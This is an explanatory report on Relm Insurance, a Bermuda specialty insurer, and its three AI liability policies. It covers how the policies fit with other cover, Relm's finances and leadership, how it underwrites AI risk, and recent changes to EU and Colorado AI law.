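# Relm Insurance and its AI liability policies under Joseph Ziolkowski

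## Relm, its founder and the kind of insurance it sells

Relm Insurance Ltd. is a specialty insurer in Bermuda that insures companies in industries most insurers have been slow to cover, such as cryptocurrency, cannabis, spaceflight and artificial intelligence. Its founder, Joseph Ziolkowski, is chief executive. On 14 January 2025, Relm Insurance (2025) announced three policies for losses that AI causes: NOVAAI, PONTAAI and RESCAAI. NOVAAI is for businesses that build or sell AI products. PONTAAI is for organisations that use or develop AI and whose existing liability insurance may exclude AI risks. RESCAAI covers a company's own losses rather than claims against it.

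All three rest on the working parts of ordinary business insurance, which are easiest to see in an invented case.

### How a liability policy works

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications. A customer discovers that the software rejected good candidates for a year and demands $3 million (the claim). The company has errors and omissions (E&O) cover, which pays for financial loss that a customer blames on a faulty service or product. Its policy has a limit of $2 million, the most the insurer will pay, and a retention of $100,000, the first part of the loss, which the company pays itself. If the company and the customer settle for $1.5 million, the company pays $100,000 and the insurer pays $1.4 million. If the customer gets the full $3 million, the insurer pays $2 million and the company pays the other $1 million. Lawyers' fees often count against the limit in policies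 of this kind, so a long defence leaves less for the settlement. A company that wants more protection can buy an excess policy, which starts to pay when the first policy's limit is used up.

E&O is a form of third-party liability cover, which applies when someone else claims that the policyholder harmed them. If an AI model that a company rents from a supplier stops working for a week and the company loses that week's sales, but nobody sues, E&O cover pays nothing. The company would need first-party cover, which pays for a policyholder's own losses.

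An insurance policy usually opens with a broad promise of coverage, which later exclusions narrow. A buyer therefore learns rather little from a list of what is covered without also reading the exclusions. For example, a discrimination exclusion would remove coverage for a lawsuit by job applicants who believe a company's sorting software marked down women, which is about the most likely lawsuit such a company could face. A carveback restores part of the coverage an exclusion removes, and Relm Insurance lists one for discrimination among NOVAAI's highlights.

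Insurers usually write professional and technology liability on a "claims-made" basis: the policy in force when a claim arrives is the one that pays, even if the mistake happened earlier. Most such policies also have a retroactive date and don't cover mistakes made before it. For example, a policy that runs through 2026 with a retroactive date of 1 January 2025 would cover a customer's complaint in March 2026 about an error from June 2025, but not about one from November 2024. If the customer didn't complain about the June 2025 error until February 2027, the company would need a 2027 policy that keeps the old retroactive date, or an extension for late claims. A flaw in a model can go unnoticed for a long time, so a company buying its first AI policy may find that errors in its older systems predate the retroactive date and aren't covered.

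### Silent AI

An accountant uses a chatbot to draft tax advice. The chatbot invents a deduction, the tax office fines the client, and the client sues. The accountant's policy, drafted ten years ago without chatbots in mind, covers negligence in "professional services". The accountant will argue that this includes bad advice, whatever produced it. The insurer may answer that it based its premium on the judgement of a qualified person. The policy doesn't settle the argument, because it neither grants nor excludes cover for AI losses. People in insurance call this uncertainty "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" of the 2010s, when insurers found that old policies might have to pay for hacking.

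Relm markets its AI policies to buyers who are unsure whether their existing insurance covers losses caused by AI. In January 2025 it wrote that many traditional liability policies may exclude AI risks or "remain ominously silent" about them. This is a seller's description and a bit one-sided, because courts in the United States and England tend to read an ambiguous clause against the insurer that wrote it, so silence may well favour the policyholder. But the policyholder can't be certain of that before a loss, and the insurer can add an AI exclusion at the next renewal, as some now do. Affirmative cover, which is sold for a premium, removes this doubt by stating that the policy applies to losses caused by AI.

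### From the Bahamas to Bermuda

Ziolkowski worked in cryptocurrency insurance before AI insurance. He had earlier run two insurance businesses in the Bahamas, Long Cay Captive Management and Port Royal Insurance Company, according to Relm Insurance's *Home-grown team drives specialty insurer Relm*, a 2023 profile. In 2018 and 2019 he pitched regulators on an insurer for digital asset companies. Most of them knew the field only through its scandals, and he said of the meetings, "their eyes glaze over." In Bermuda, which had passed a Digital Asset Business Act in 2018, he found officials who understood the technology and were assigning staff to it.

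The Bermuda Monetary Authority, the island's financial regulator, licensed Relm in December 2019. According to the Government of Bermuda's *New Insurer Relm Offers Cover for Cryptocurrency, Cannabis Businesses*, Deltec International Group, a Bahamas-based financial group, owned Relm and supplied its underwriting capacity. Relm began by offering digital asset, cannabis and hemp businesses cover for custody of digital assets, directors' and officers' liability, professional liability, cyber incidents and crime. The same announcement lists AI, autonomous vehicles and the gig economy as sectors for later. Intelligent Insurer's *Relm launches with cryptocurrency and cannabis insurance solutions* (2020) reported the start of operations on 3 March 2020.

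Relm says that in December 2020 it became the first commercial insurer in Bermuda with the "Innovative Insurer – General Business" authorisation, a licence class for insurers with new products or methods. Intelligent Insurer's *New reinsurance business that accepts crypto and fiat enters market* (2022) described Relm as still the only commercial insurer with that licence in April 2022, when it launched Relm II, a reinsurer that accepts cryptocurrency as well as ordinary money as collateral. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Insurance Registration Statistics* (2025) shows that Soter Insurance Limited joined the class in December 2024.

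Relm has expanded abroad partly through firms that arrange or underwrite insurance without carrying the risk themselves. In 2024 it bought B&F Partners, a Dubai firm with a Category 4 licence from the local financial regulator, according to InsurTech Insights' *Bermuda-based Relm Insurance ventures into MENA market*. That category is for firms that arrange and advise rather than carry risk. In December 2024 Relm announced a US managing general agent (MGA), a firm that underwrites and issues policies on behalf of an insurer that carries the risk. A British MGA followed in October 2025, with Bridgehaven Specialty UK as the carrier for AI and other risks (Relm Insurance, 2025). In August 2026 Relm put Timothy Powell in Sydney to build a business across Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong, according to Libatique's *Insurance moves* (2026).

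Relm describes its US arm as licensed in all 50 states, but the licence belongs to an agency. Relm Insurance, the insurer, states in its legal notice that it has no authorisation outside Bermuda and deals only through licensed brokers. A buyer in London or Chicago therefore has to check which company is named on the policy. This matters a good deal in the United States, because state guarantee funds generally do not cover claims when an insurer without a state licence fails.

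### Who owns Relm

Deltec owned Relm at the start, but it is unclear who owns it now. The closest evidence comes from Britain, where companies must name the people who control them. Endole's *Relm INS UK Ltd*, a copy of the British register data, shows that Jean Chalopin and Domingo Torres Pantin replaced Christian Davies, a Relm executive, as controllers of Relm's UK company on 13 December 2024.

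Fortune's *Why did FTX buy into a U.S. bank* (2022) reported that Chalopin, a co-creator of the cartoon *Inspector Gadget*, was chairman of Deltec that year. OffshoreAlert's *Jean Chalopin* page calls him Deltec's largest shareholder. Chalopin or Deltec may still back the Bermuda insurer too, but this is a guess, because the UK company is tiny, with about £55,000 in assets in November 2024, and the British register does not cover the shares of Relm Insurance Ltd.

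### How much it can afford to lose

The best figures for Relm's size are its own. Relm Insurance's *Growing strong with our markets*, a timeline on the company's website, gives its net admitted assets, meaning the assets that a regulator lets an insurer count:

| End of year | Net admitted assets |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $57.2 million |
| 2022 | $94.7 million |
| 2023 | $139 million |
| 2024 | $139 million |
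| 2025 | $213 million |

The repeated asset figure of $139 million for 2023 and 2024 is odd. Relm may have had a flat year, or someone may have typed the same number twice; steady growth between 2023 and 2025 would have put 2024 at about $172 million. The timeline has other problems. December 2020 comes before March 2020, one policy launch appears under both April and June 2026, and the space policies are dated April 2026, although Relm Insurance's *Relm Launches Insurance Products to Bring Resilience to Innovators* (2025) announced them in December 2025. The month of the AI launch is correct, since *Relm launches new insurance solutions for AI liability* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025) covered it that same week. The asset figures have no similar outside check, but Relm's annual statements would show which figure is right. Relm files them with the Bermuda regulator, with Deloitte as auditor, according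 to Relm Insurance's *A Message from Our CEO*, a letter from late 2022.

Relm could not lose the full $213 million and survive, because it owes part of that money on past claims or must hold it against policies that are still running. The rest is capital, and the timeline has no figure for it. If those obligations came to $130 million, a number chosen purely for illustration, Relm would have $83 million in capital. Coverager's *Relm launches ALPHA* reports that Relm offers up to $5 million on a policy for investment managers. Seventeen losses at that limit would use up the $83 million.

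Seventeen unrelated disasters in a year would be very unlikely, but AI losses may be related, because many policyholders may depend on the same model from the same supplier, and one fault could cause all their claims at once. An insurer of Relm's size can respond by keeping its limits small and buying reinsurance, which passes part of its risk to other insurers. Davies said in Invezz's *Relm executive says insurers lack capacity for Bybit-scale crypto hacks* (2026) that even the entire world market lacks the capacity for a loss like the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit in February 2025, roughly seven times all the assets that Relm reports.

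Relm worked for years with little outside reinsurance. In the 2023 profile, Ziolkowski spoke of underwriting "with no reinsurance support", presumably meaning support from outside reinsurers, since Relm II already existed to bring in capital. According to its own timeline, the company secured treaty reinsurance, a standing agreement that covers a whole portfolio, "across global portfolio" in July 2023. The one-line entry does not name the reinsurer or give the share of risk covered, so an outsider cannot work out how much of a large AI loss would stay with Relm.

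The other common test of an insurer's strength is a rating. Since December 2021, Relm has held an "A, Exceptional", the third-highest grade from Demotech, an American agency that rates insurers' financial stability. Many brokers and corporate buyers insist on a rating from another agency, AM Best, and Relm does not appear to have one. *Security and resilience are behind everything we do*, Relm's page about its financial strength, cites only Demotech. Around the turn of 2023, Trisura Specialty, an insurer with an A- from AM Best, agreed to issue policies for Relm's American digital asset clients. Relm called access to AM Best-rated paper "a significant milestone". Under this kind of arrangement, known as fronting, a client holds a policy from the rated company while another insurer takes on most of the risk. Relm announced the deal two years before its AI policies existed.

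In its favour, Relm says that it has no debt and that Marsh & McLennan reviews its claims reserves every year. In late 2022, as the crypto exchange FTX was collapsing, Ziolkowski wrote that Relm held about 95% of its assets in cash or US Treasury bills. Relm was one of the insurers of two FTX companies. Those holdings were cautious, but they have no bearing on whether its premiums were high enough.

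### The people in charge

Ziolkowski still leads the company and sits on its board, but much of the team around him is new. In *Relm strengthens executive leadership with Bermuda and UK appointments*, Jimenez-Sanchez (2026) reported that Shane Doyle became chief underwriting officer in February 2026, with the final word on which risks Relm takes and at what price. Doyle had earlier been chief executive of Zurich Financial Services Australia and two smaller firms, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Relm adds trio to C-suite as expansion accelerates, names Shane Doyle CUO*. In August 2026, Sue Crawford, who came from the broker Acrisure, took over distribution, the work of getting policies to clients through brokers. Relm Insurance said she reports to Doyle.

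She replaced Davies, whose surname now appears as Capes-Davies and who became group head of innovation and digital capital. Of these three, only he was already with Relm when it launched the AI policies. Relm Insurance's *Board & Management* page still listed all of them in their posts in late November 2026, and it listed no separate head of AI insurance. Mike Morales runs claims.

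## What the three AI policies cover and where they may not pay

Relm has not published the contract wording of NOVAAI, PONTAAI or RESCAAI, so outsiders have to work from its marketing, which consists of the January 2025 launch statement, an article Relm wrote about each policy in the following weeks, and a few other web pages. This material is fairly specific. Relm described a handful of hypothetical claims, named ordinary policies that might not pay them, and explained how its own policies would help.

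### How PONTAAI fits over other policies

Relm Insurance calls PONTAAI an "excess Difference in Conditions / Wrap policy" in its February 2025 article *Relm's PONTAAI Solution*. Difference in conditions (DIC) cover applies when an underlying policy's terms don't cover a loss, for example because of an exclusion. "Wrap" means that PONTAAI sits over all of the insured company's liability policies, such as cyber, professional indemnity and general liability.

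When a claim arrives, a policy of this type would normally work like this:

1. The company reports the claim to its ordinary insurers and to Relm.
2. If an ordinary policy covers the claim, that policy pays first, and PONTAAI pays what remains above its limit.
3. If the ordinary policies exclude the claim, PONTAAI "drops down" and pays from the bottom, after the company has paid a retention.
4. Either way, PONTAAI pays only if the claim also meets PONTAAI's own terms.

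A DIC policy has its own definitions and exclusions, so it does not guarantee payment of every claim that other insurers refuse. Relm had some experience with DIC policies because it already sold one for company directors (Insurance Journal, June 2024).

In the launch statement, Relm Insurance listed eight kinds of "artificial intelligence liability" that PONTAAI covers:

- professional negligence
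- infringement of intellectual property
- personal injury, which in insurance usually means harms such as defamation or wrongful arrest
- discrimination
- privacy breach
- bodily injury
- property damage
- violation of AI regulations

This list is unusually wide for one liability policy. Professional policies often leave out bodily injury, and general liability policies often leave out professional mistakes, so a company normally needs at least two policies to cover both.

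### The clinic and the wrong diagnosis

Relm's main example for PONTAAI is a private healthcare provider that uses an AI tool to help diagnose patients. The tool gets a serious condition wrong, treatment starts late, and the patient suffers severe complications. The patient sues the clinic for negligence and leaves the AI vendor alone. Relm goes through four policies that might not pay:

- Medical malpractice insurance may exclude claims that stem from computer failures, or may not mention them.
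- The clinic's general liability policy will typically exclude bodily injury that arises from professional health care.
- Product liability insurance typically covers the AI vendor, not a clinic that uses the product.
- Technology E&O insurance, which vendors also buy, excludes bodily injury.

The gap is smaller than the list suggests. Product liability and technology E&O are the vendor's policies, so they wouldn't be expected to defend the clinic. The vendor's product liability policy could matter later, if the clinic sues the vendor to recover its money. General liability isn't meant to cover medical mistakes. But there's a decent chance that the clinic's malpractice policy would pay, because a missed diagnosis is among the most ordinary malpractice claims, whatever software the clinic used. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from one of the world's largest insurers,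 predicts that many AI incidents will look like familiar claims, including negligent advice and bodily injury. The clinic needs PONTAAI mainly if its malpractice policy has an AI or computer exclusion or too small a limit.

As an invented example, suppose the patient's settlement and the legal costs total $3.5 million. The clinic has a malpractice policy with a $2 million limit and a PONTAAI policy with a $5 million limit and a $100,000 retention, which applies only when PONTAAI pays first.

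If the malpractice policy pays its full $2 million, PONTAAI pays the remaining $1.5 million and the clinic pays nothing. If the malpractice policy excludes AI, the clinic pays $100,000 and PONTAAI pays $3.4 million.

If the malpractice policy does not mention AI, the two insurers may dispute who pays first while the patient's claim is pending. Relm owes $1.5 million if the malpractice policy applies and $3.4 million if it does not, so $1.9 million depends on how a court would read that policy. The malpractice insurer has $2 million at stake. Under some DIC policies, the DIC insurer pays when an underlying insurer refuses, then pursues that insurer for the money. This would help the clinic, but it is not clear whether PONTAAI includes such a term.

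These sums assume that legal costs count against both limits, as they do in Coaction Specialty's *Coaction Collaborator Excess Side-A DIC Declarations* (2023), another insurer's specimen DIC policy for directors. They also assume that the malpractice policy has no retention, that PONTAAI covers claims removed from the malpractice policy by an AI exclusion, and that the misdiagnosis meets PONTAAI's definition of AI liability.

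### When neither policy pays

That last assumption may be the weakest. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) reproduces an exclusion that some insurers now use for any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". This wording is much broader than Relm's description of PONTAAI as protection for liability "resulting from failures in AI-driven decision-making".

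For example, suppose a doctor misreads a scan without any help and then asks a chatbot to tidy up the notes. The malpractice insurer can refuse to pay because the claim "involves" generative AI, and Relm can refuse because the doctor made the mistake and no AI failed. Both insurers could be right under their own contracts, leaving the clinic with no cover despite having two policies. To dispute both refusals, the clinic would have to tell one insurer that AI hardly mattered and the other that AI caused the mistake. A buyer can avoid this only by comparing the definition of AI in PONTAAI with the exclusions in its other policies, preferably before signing.

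The same exclusion would probably not apply to Relm's own clinic example, because Relm describes the diagnostic tool as predictive and the exclusion concerns generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

Relm's other PONTAAI example is a logistics firm whose AI planning tool gives bad routes. Shipments arrive late and clients impose financial penalties. The firm's cyber policy pays only for security failures, and its technology E&O policy excludes performance problems with other companies' AI tools. PONTAAI is supposed to fill the gap, but insurers often exclude penalties a company has agreed to in a contract. Relm does not explain whether PONTAAI would pay the penalties or only damages the firm would owe even if its contracts set no penalties.

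It's hard to tell how often companies like the clinic and the logistics firm face such claims. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. But Regulation Tomorrow (2026) cites research by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. These findings could both be true, since a company can lose money on AI without anyone suing. Such losses would be a reason to buy RESCAAI but little reason to buy PONTAAI.

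### NOVAAI, for companies that sell AI

NOVAAI combines cyber insurance with technology E&O cover. Relm says the policy covers errors and failures in the AI products and services a company sells, legal disputes over AI-generated content, breaches of AI regulations, and "deep-fake" digital crime.

Relm Insurance's *Relm's NOVAAI Solution* contains the example that best shows what is different about the policy. A technology company sells software that reads résumés, filters candidates and conducts automated interviews. Regulators discover that the software discriminates against certain groups. In a second version, the model has learned from past hiring decisions and gives lower scores to graduates of historically Black colleges. Clients and candidates sue, and regulators investigate the company for the bias and for skipping its annual bias audits.

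NOVAAI's discrimination carveback would restore some cover for those lawsuits, but Relm has not published the clause, so the extent of that cover is unclear. It could cover lawsuits by both clients and rejected candidates, including damages, or it might cover only legal costs or only claims by clients. If the company had used the tool to choose its own staff, the lawsuits would look like employment claims, which companies usually insure under a separate employment practices policy.

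In another of Relm's examples, "MediAI Solutions" sells a tool that helps doctors detect heart disease. The tool was trained mostly on data from male patients and misses heart attacks in women. Relm says that NOVAAI would cover claims of negligence and breach of contract by healthcare institutions. It doesn't mention claims by patients, who could also sue MediAI. In its PONTAAI article, Relm writes that technology E&O policies exclude bodily injury, so MediAI may also need PONTAAI or a product liability policy.

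### RESCAAI, for companies that rely on someone else's AI

RESCAAI is first-party cover, so it pays for the policyholder's own losses without anyone having to sue. It applies when AI from an outside supplier fails or suffers a security breach. According to Relm Insurance's *Relm’s RESCAAI Solution*, it covers income lost while operations are disrupted, income lost to bad publicity, and the costs of recalling products and investigating what went wrong.

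Relm's example is a toy maker that builds another company's voice AI into its toys. A software update introduces a bug, the toys behave unpredictably around children, and the toy maker has to recall them. RESCAAI would reimburse recall expenses, and the other parts of the policy might pay for lost sales and for finding the bug. Relm lists the cost of compensating customers and making replacement toys among the toy maker's exposures, but doesn't clearly promise to cover it. If a toy had hurt a child, the family's lawsuit would be a third-party claim, and the toy maker would need product liability insurance or PONTAAI.

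In another example, hackers knock out an online shop's recommendation engine on Black Friday. Cyber policies often pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, and on Black Friday the shop could lose a lot of sales in that time. Relm has not disclosed whether RESCAAI has a waiting period. It is also unclear what counts as a failure besides the engine going offline. A supplier might release an update that makes the recommendations slightly worse for a month, or retire a model that the shop depends on. Both are quite normal in AI, and the shop could lose just as much money.

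| Policy | Buyer | Trigger | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOVAAI | Companies that build or sell AI | A claim or investigation over the AI product, or a cyber incident or deepfake crime that the policy covers | Damages, legal costs, and fines where the law allows |
| PONTAAI | Organisations that use or develop AI and have liability policies that may exclude it | One of the eight kinds of AI liability, where other policies exclude the claim or run out | Damages, legal costs, and civil fines where the law allows |
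| RESCAAI | Companies that use a supplier's AI or build it into their products | A failure or breach of the supplier's AI | Lost income, recall expenses and investigation costs |

Relm's *Redefining Risk* argues for AI insurance by citing the well-known case of a multinational that lost $25 million in Hong Kong after fraudsters used deepfakes of senior managers on a video call. Only NOVAAI lists cover for deepfake crime, and Relm aims it at companies that sell AI. PONTAAI pays for claims that others bring against the policyholder, and RESCAAI's four covers do not include stolen money. Going by the published descriptions, a multinational that only uses AI would need a crime policy to cover such a loss.

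### Fines, and which AI laws now apply

Relm promises to pay regulatory fines under NOVAAI and PONTAAI only "where legally insurable". Some countries and US states let insurers pay certain fines, and others forbid it. If a company spends $300,000 on lawyers during an investigation and then receives a $1 million fine in a place that forbids insuring it, NOVAAI could pay for the lawyers, less any retention, but the company would have to pay the fine. Some policies state that the most favourable law with a connection to the case decides whether a fine is insurable, but Relm has not said whether its policies do.

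The laws that Relm cited in early 2025 have also changed. In its MediAI example, the company faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed those rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products. The earlier date applies to hiring software. The later one probably applies to MediAI's tool, because EU law generally treats diagnostic software as a medical device. If so, MediAI could not receive the fine in Relm's example until August 2028.

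Other EU duties already apply. Companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for older ones, according to the British law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS says bans on AI systems that produce sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. A NOVAAI buyer that sells an image generator could therefore break the Act today.

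Relm's PONTAAI article also mentions Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. The law requires companies to be open about automated tools that influence important decisions about people, and to keep records. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

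The new law also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Any Colorado penalty for the hiring tool's bias itself would now probably come from older civil rights law, which does not mention AI. Whether such a penalty counts as a "violation of AI regulations" under PONTAAI, or under NOVAAI's similar cover, depends on definitions that Relm has not published.

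### Exclusions that a buyer should look for

Relm has confirmed very few of its own exclusions. The discrimination carveback implies that NOVAAI has a discrimination exclusion, and both liability policies limit payment for fines. The best guide to the rest is Relm's *Tech E&O for AI Products*, which describes what insurers commonly exclude from technology E&O policies. Relm doesn't present these exclusions as its own terms, but at least some of them probably appear in NOVAAI.

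Insurers often exclude problems that the policyholder knew about before the policy began. This is difficult for AI companies because careful developers test their models and record the failures. According to the guide, a company that knows of a specific failure and neither fixes nor discloses it may lose cover for claims about it. A developer with a thorough test report has more to disclose than one that never tested its model, so it makes sense to give the insurer the whole report when applying.

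Standard policies also exclude intentional wrongdoing, including the knowing use of training data without permission. In one of Relm's NOVAAI examples, a game studio uses a model trained on characters from popular games, films and comics, and the model produces avatars that look like them. Relm says the damages and legal costs would be insurable. They might not be if the studio's emails showed that it knew the training data was unlicensed.

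Patents are another common exclusion. Relm lists patents as well as copyrights among the gaps that PONTAAI fills, which suggests wider cover than usual, but its NOVAAI article mentions only copyright disputes. A company worried about patent claims may want written confirmation of whether its policy covers them.

Contractual guarantees may cause the most trouble in practice. The guide describes a model update that cuts accuracy from 95% to 88% and costs a customer $1.2 million. If the customer says the vendor was careless, E&O cover will probably apply. If the vendor had guaranteed 95% in the contract and the customer sues only for breach of that guarantee, the insurer may refuse to pay because the vendor took on that liability voluntarily.

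### What Relm has not disclosed

Relm Insurance's main page on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence Insurance*, describes AI risks in general terms and gives no policy wordings, limits or prices. Relm does not appear to have published them elsewhere, or to have said how many of the three policies it has sold or whether it has paid a claim under any of them. Outside coverage does not supply these details either. The Royal Gazette's *Relm Insurance launches AI suite of products* (2025) reported the launch largely in Relm's words, and the legal scholar Anat Lior's descriptions of PONTAAI and RESCAAI in *The Evolving Landscape of AI Insurance* (2025) closely follow the launch statement. Relm was apparently still pursuing the business in August 2026, when, according to *Insurance moves*, its new head of distribution was promoting AI among other lines to brokers.

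The nearest thing to a published limit is in Relm Insurance's *NOVAFINTECH*, which describes a related policy for financial technology suppliers that includes AI liability and has a limit of up to $5 million. If NOVAAI has a similar limit, it would satisfy many corporate customers, who typically ask suppliers for $2 million to $5 million of technology E&O cover, according to Relm's guide. For larger contracts that require $10 million or more, the supplier would also have to buy an excess policy.

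## How Relm judges AI risk and what its leaders say about it

An insurer of AI products has few past claims to study, unlike a car insurer, which can look up how often thousands of similar drivers crashed last year. The AI insurer has to estimate the chance of a loss from what it can learn about each applicant, and it usually charges extra in case the estimate is wrong.

### Setting a price without past claims

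Suppose an insurer thinks that each of 500 software companies has a 1% chance in any year of a $2 million claim. It expects five claims a year, costing $10 million, or $20,000 per company. If expenses and profit take 40% of the premium, each company has to pay about $33,000, and the insurer collects nearly $17 million. If the true chance is 2%, it should expect ten claims costing $20 million, which is more than all the premiums. Selling more policies wouldn't help, because their prices would be based on the same wrong estimate.

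Asked about space cargo and psychedelic therapy clinics in May 2026, Davies told Invezz that Relm builds its models from clients' data, its own experience of a sector, and comparable risks in other industries. "Unknown risks command higher premiums," he said. For an AI hiring tool, the obvious comparisons would be ordinary recruitment software and human recruiters.

Crypto insurance prices show roughly how large the extra charge can be. In December 2022, a Canadian broker put the cost of crime cover at $30,000 to $40,000 per $1 million for a digital asset trader, against about $5,000 for a traditional securities trader, according to Carrier Management (2022). Some of that difference was surely due to a higher chance of theft, and some to doubt about what that chance was. With so few past losses, it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

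### How Relm reviews an applicant

Ziolkowski calls Relm's method "merit-based, account-focused underwriting", meaning it judges the company rather than its industry. In Below The Fold's *'Backing bold ideas' Insurance for the next gen*, a 2025 podcast interview in Dubai, he said many of Relm's decisions from 2020 to 2022 were "very manual". Underwriters went through each applicant's financial statements, shareholder records, investor presentations and remaining cash. Relm also insists that applicants be open. In the 2023 Relm Insurance profile, Ziolkowski argued that this keeps out dubious companies because they won't submit to the questions.

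The review can change a policy's terms as well as its price. Captive International's *The rise, not fall, of digital assets* (2022) gives two examples from Ziolkowski. A company that planned to store clients' cryptocurrency needed crime cover before any assets arrived, so Relm sold it a cheap policy and kept the right to reprice it once they did. A start-up with six months of cash might get a six-month policy that extends if it raises money. The same approach could suit an AI company that is still testing its product with a few customers, though Relm hasn't described any of its AI policies this way.

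According to Davis, in *How Relm Insurance embeds AI across underwriting, leadership and product design*, Relm built a tool that reads each application, sorts it by industry and gives the underwriter a two-page overview, including any warning signs it finds online. Davies says people still make the decisions. He also says Relm's staff try out AI products themselves and understand better how to insure them as a result.

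For AI products in particular, Relm Insurance lists what insurers typically review in its guide to technology E&O cover:

- the type of model, where it runs, and how much it does without a person
- high-stakes uses, such as finance, healthcare and law
- testing, including red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the product fail
- monitoring, documentation and plans for handling incidents
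- human oversight and rules on acceptable use
- the standard customer contract, including guarantees, disclaimers, promises to cover customers' losses and caps on liability

One of the guide's scenarios shows why autonomy and contracts matter. A bug makes an AI customer service agent pay out $500,000 in unintended refunds. If an employee had to approve each refund, the loss would probably stop after a few. If nobody noticed but the contract capped the vendor's liability at $100,000, the customer could normally recover no more than that, and the insurer would owe far less than $500,000.

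### What 10,000 applications can show

Ziolkowski said in the Dubai interview that Relm had collected more than 10,000 applications for cover and had begun using them to work faster. Davies later spoke of 13,000 to 14,000 "opportunities" in more than 40 countries. Both figures include all the industries Relm insures, including crypto, gaming and space, and the company has not published how many came from AI businesses.

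With a large file of applications, an underwriter can see which safeguards are normal and notice, for example, that an applicant is the only one of 50 medical chatbot companies without a doctor checking the answers. But the underwriter can't tell from the file how much more often that company's chatbot will harm someone. To learn that, Relm has to insure such companies and wait for claims. It also rarely finds out what happened to the applicants it turned away.

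Even a good claims record would be weak evidence of low risk at first. If Relm insured 200 AI companies for a year and had no claims, each company's true chance of a claim could still be 1.5% a year, because at that rate about one year in twenty would pass without any. Claims can also arrive long after the mistake that caused them, so a first year without claims is the least informative.

Besides applications, Relm can draw on its experience with clients and claims. In May 2025, Ziolkowski told The Royal Gazette that Relm had thousands of clients (*Relm sees sky-high opportunities in satellite business*). Davies says it has handled many more claims in its sectors than most newer competitors, though he was talking mainly about digital assets. Relm might learn about a start-up's management from a claim over stolen cryptocurrency, but that wouldn't help it much in estimating how often a diagnostic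 model misses a tumour.

### What Ziolkowski has said about AI

Ziolkowski has talked much more about crypto and new industries in general than about AI. In December 2022 he named AI as one of several technologies that would have a "profound impact" on how companies operate. He made his more specific remarks about AI around the launch of Relm's AI policies in January 2025.

That month he told Snape (2025), in *Relm CEO on insuring the ‘next economic frontiers’*, that insurers often respond to new risks by restricting cover. "Observing this trend among major insurers helps us identify gaps we can address," he said. This is a sensible way to find customers, but the major insurers may have had a good reason to restrict cover. The companies keenest to buy it from Relm may be the ones that know their AI is likely to go wrong.

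While developing the policies, Relm also hired outside lawyers to study AI regulation and silent AI. In this interview he treated silent AI as a danger to insurers, but Relm's marketing presents it as a danger to buyers.

Ziolkowski's best-known theme is that insurance in general "always lags behind innovation". He said this in Dubai in 2025 and used nearly the same words about crypto in a CNBC interview, included in Relm Insurance's *Exploring the Future of Crypto Insurance*. In that interview, he predicted that loss data would eventually appear and other insurers would follow. If AI goes the same way, Relm's head start will shrink as the risk gets easier to price. In September 2025, he told Waters (2025), in *Lack of dialogue in insurance stifles emerging tech coverage*, that insurers weren't asking the right questions about emerging industries.

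He has also argued that insurance helps new industries grow. On AI, he said in an early 2025 Relm Insurance article that cover gives companies "the freedom to responsibly push boundaries". In The Manila Times (2025), he called insurance "an enabling force" for the crypto economy, and in Dubai he called it the "bedrock" of any sustainable industry.

His clearest evidence comes from crypto. Dubai's virtual asset regulator won't license a company without directors' and officers', professional liability and crime insurance, so a company that can't buy them can't open there. Most AI companies don't need such a licence, but many large customers refuse to sign with an AI vendor that has no professional liability or cyber cover. His argument is therefore fairly strong for a start-up selling to banks, but rather weak for a bank that uses a chatbot internally.

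The show notes for The Future of Insurance's podcast episode *Joseph Ziolkowski, Founder & CEO, Relm Insurance* (6 January 2026) mention AI only as one of the industries that Relm insures in the Middle East. They do not mention catastrophic AI harm, such as an AI system causing deaths on a large scale, and Ziolkowski does not appear to have discussed it in his other interviews.

### Davey and Davies on where the risk lies

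Claire Davey, who led product innovation at Relm, discussed how AI differs from other risks in *AI and Insurance*, an undated interview in Journal of Cyber Policy. She said that AI can produce outcomes nobody intended and that many organisations lack mature procedures for overseeing it. She found the EU's rules fairly clear but the United States "confusing and unpredictable", because each state has its own rules and industry bodies are adding more. An insurer may have to price the same hiring tool differently in Colorado and Texas, and reprice it when either state changes its law.

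Asked whether old policies were the real problem, Davey said the bigger problem was that insurers had built their pricing and reserving models without AI in mind. That answer is more candid than most of Relm's marketing, which focuses on gaps in other insurers' policies. Relm can close a gap with a new policy, but it still has to guess how much that policy will cost in claims.

Davies is more relaxed, and told Invezz that AI liability is "no different to any other technology stack". A developer is liable if it builds something that doesn't work, and a law firm is liable if it uses a sound AI tool in the wrong way. A firm that has customised a tool may find it harder to blame the developer, because it must first show that its own changes didn't cause the fault.

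That division is sensible, but it often becomes clear only after a long dispute. If Relm insures both the developer and the law firm, it may have to pay for lawyers on both sides, and a single mistake could use up parts of two policies.

### Is AI like early cyber insurance?

Davey expects insurers to learn to model AI risk as they did cyber risk, which "seemed quite unquantifiable" until they gathered the data and tools. She adds that AI is changing much faster.

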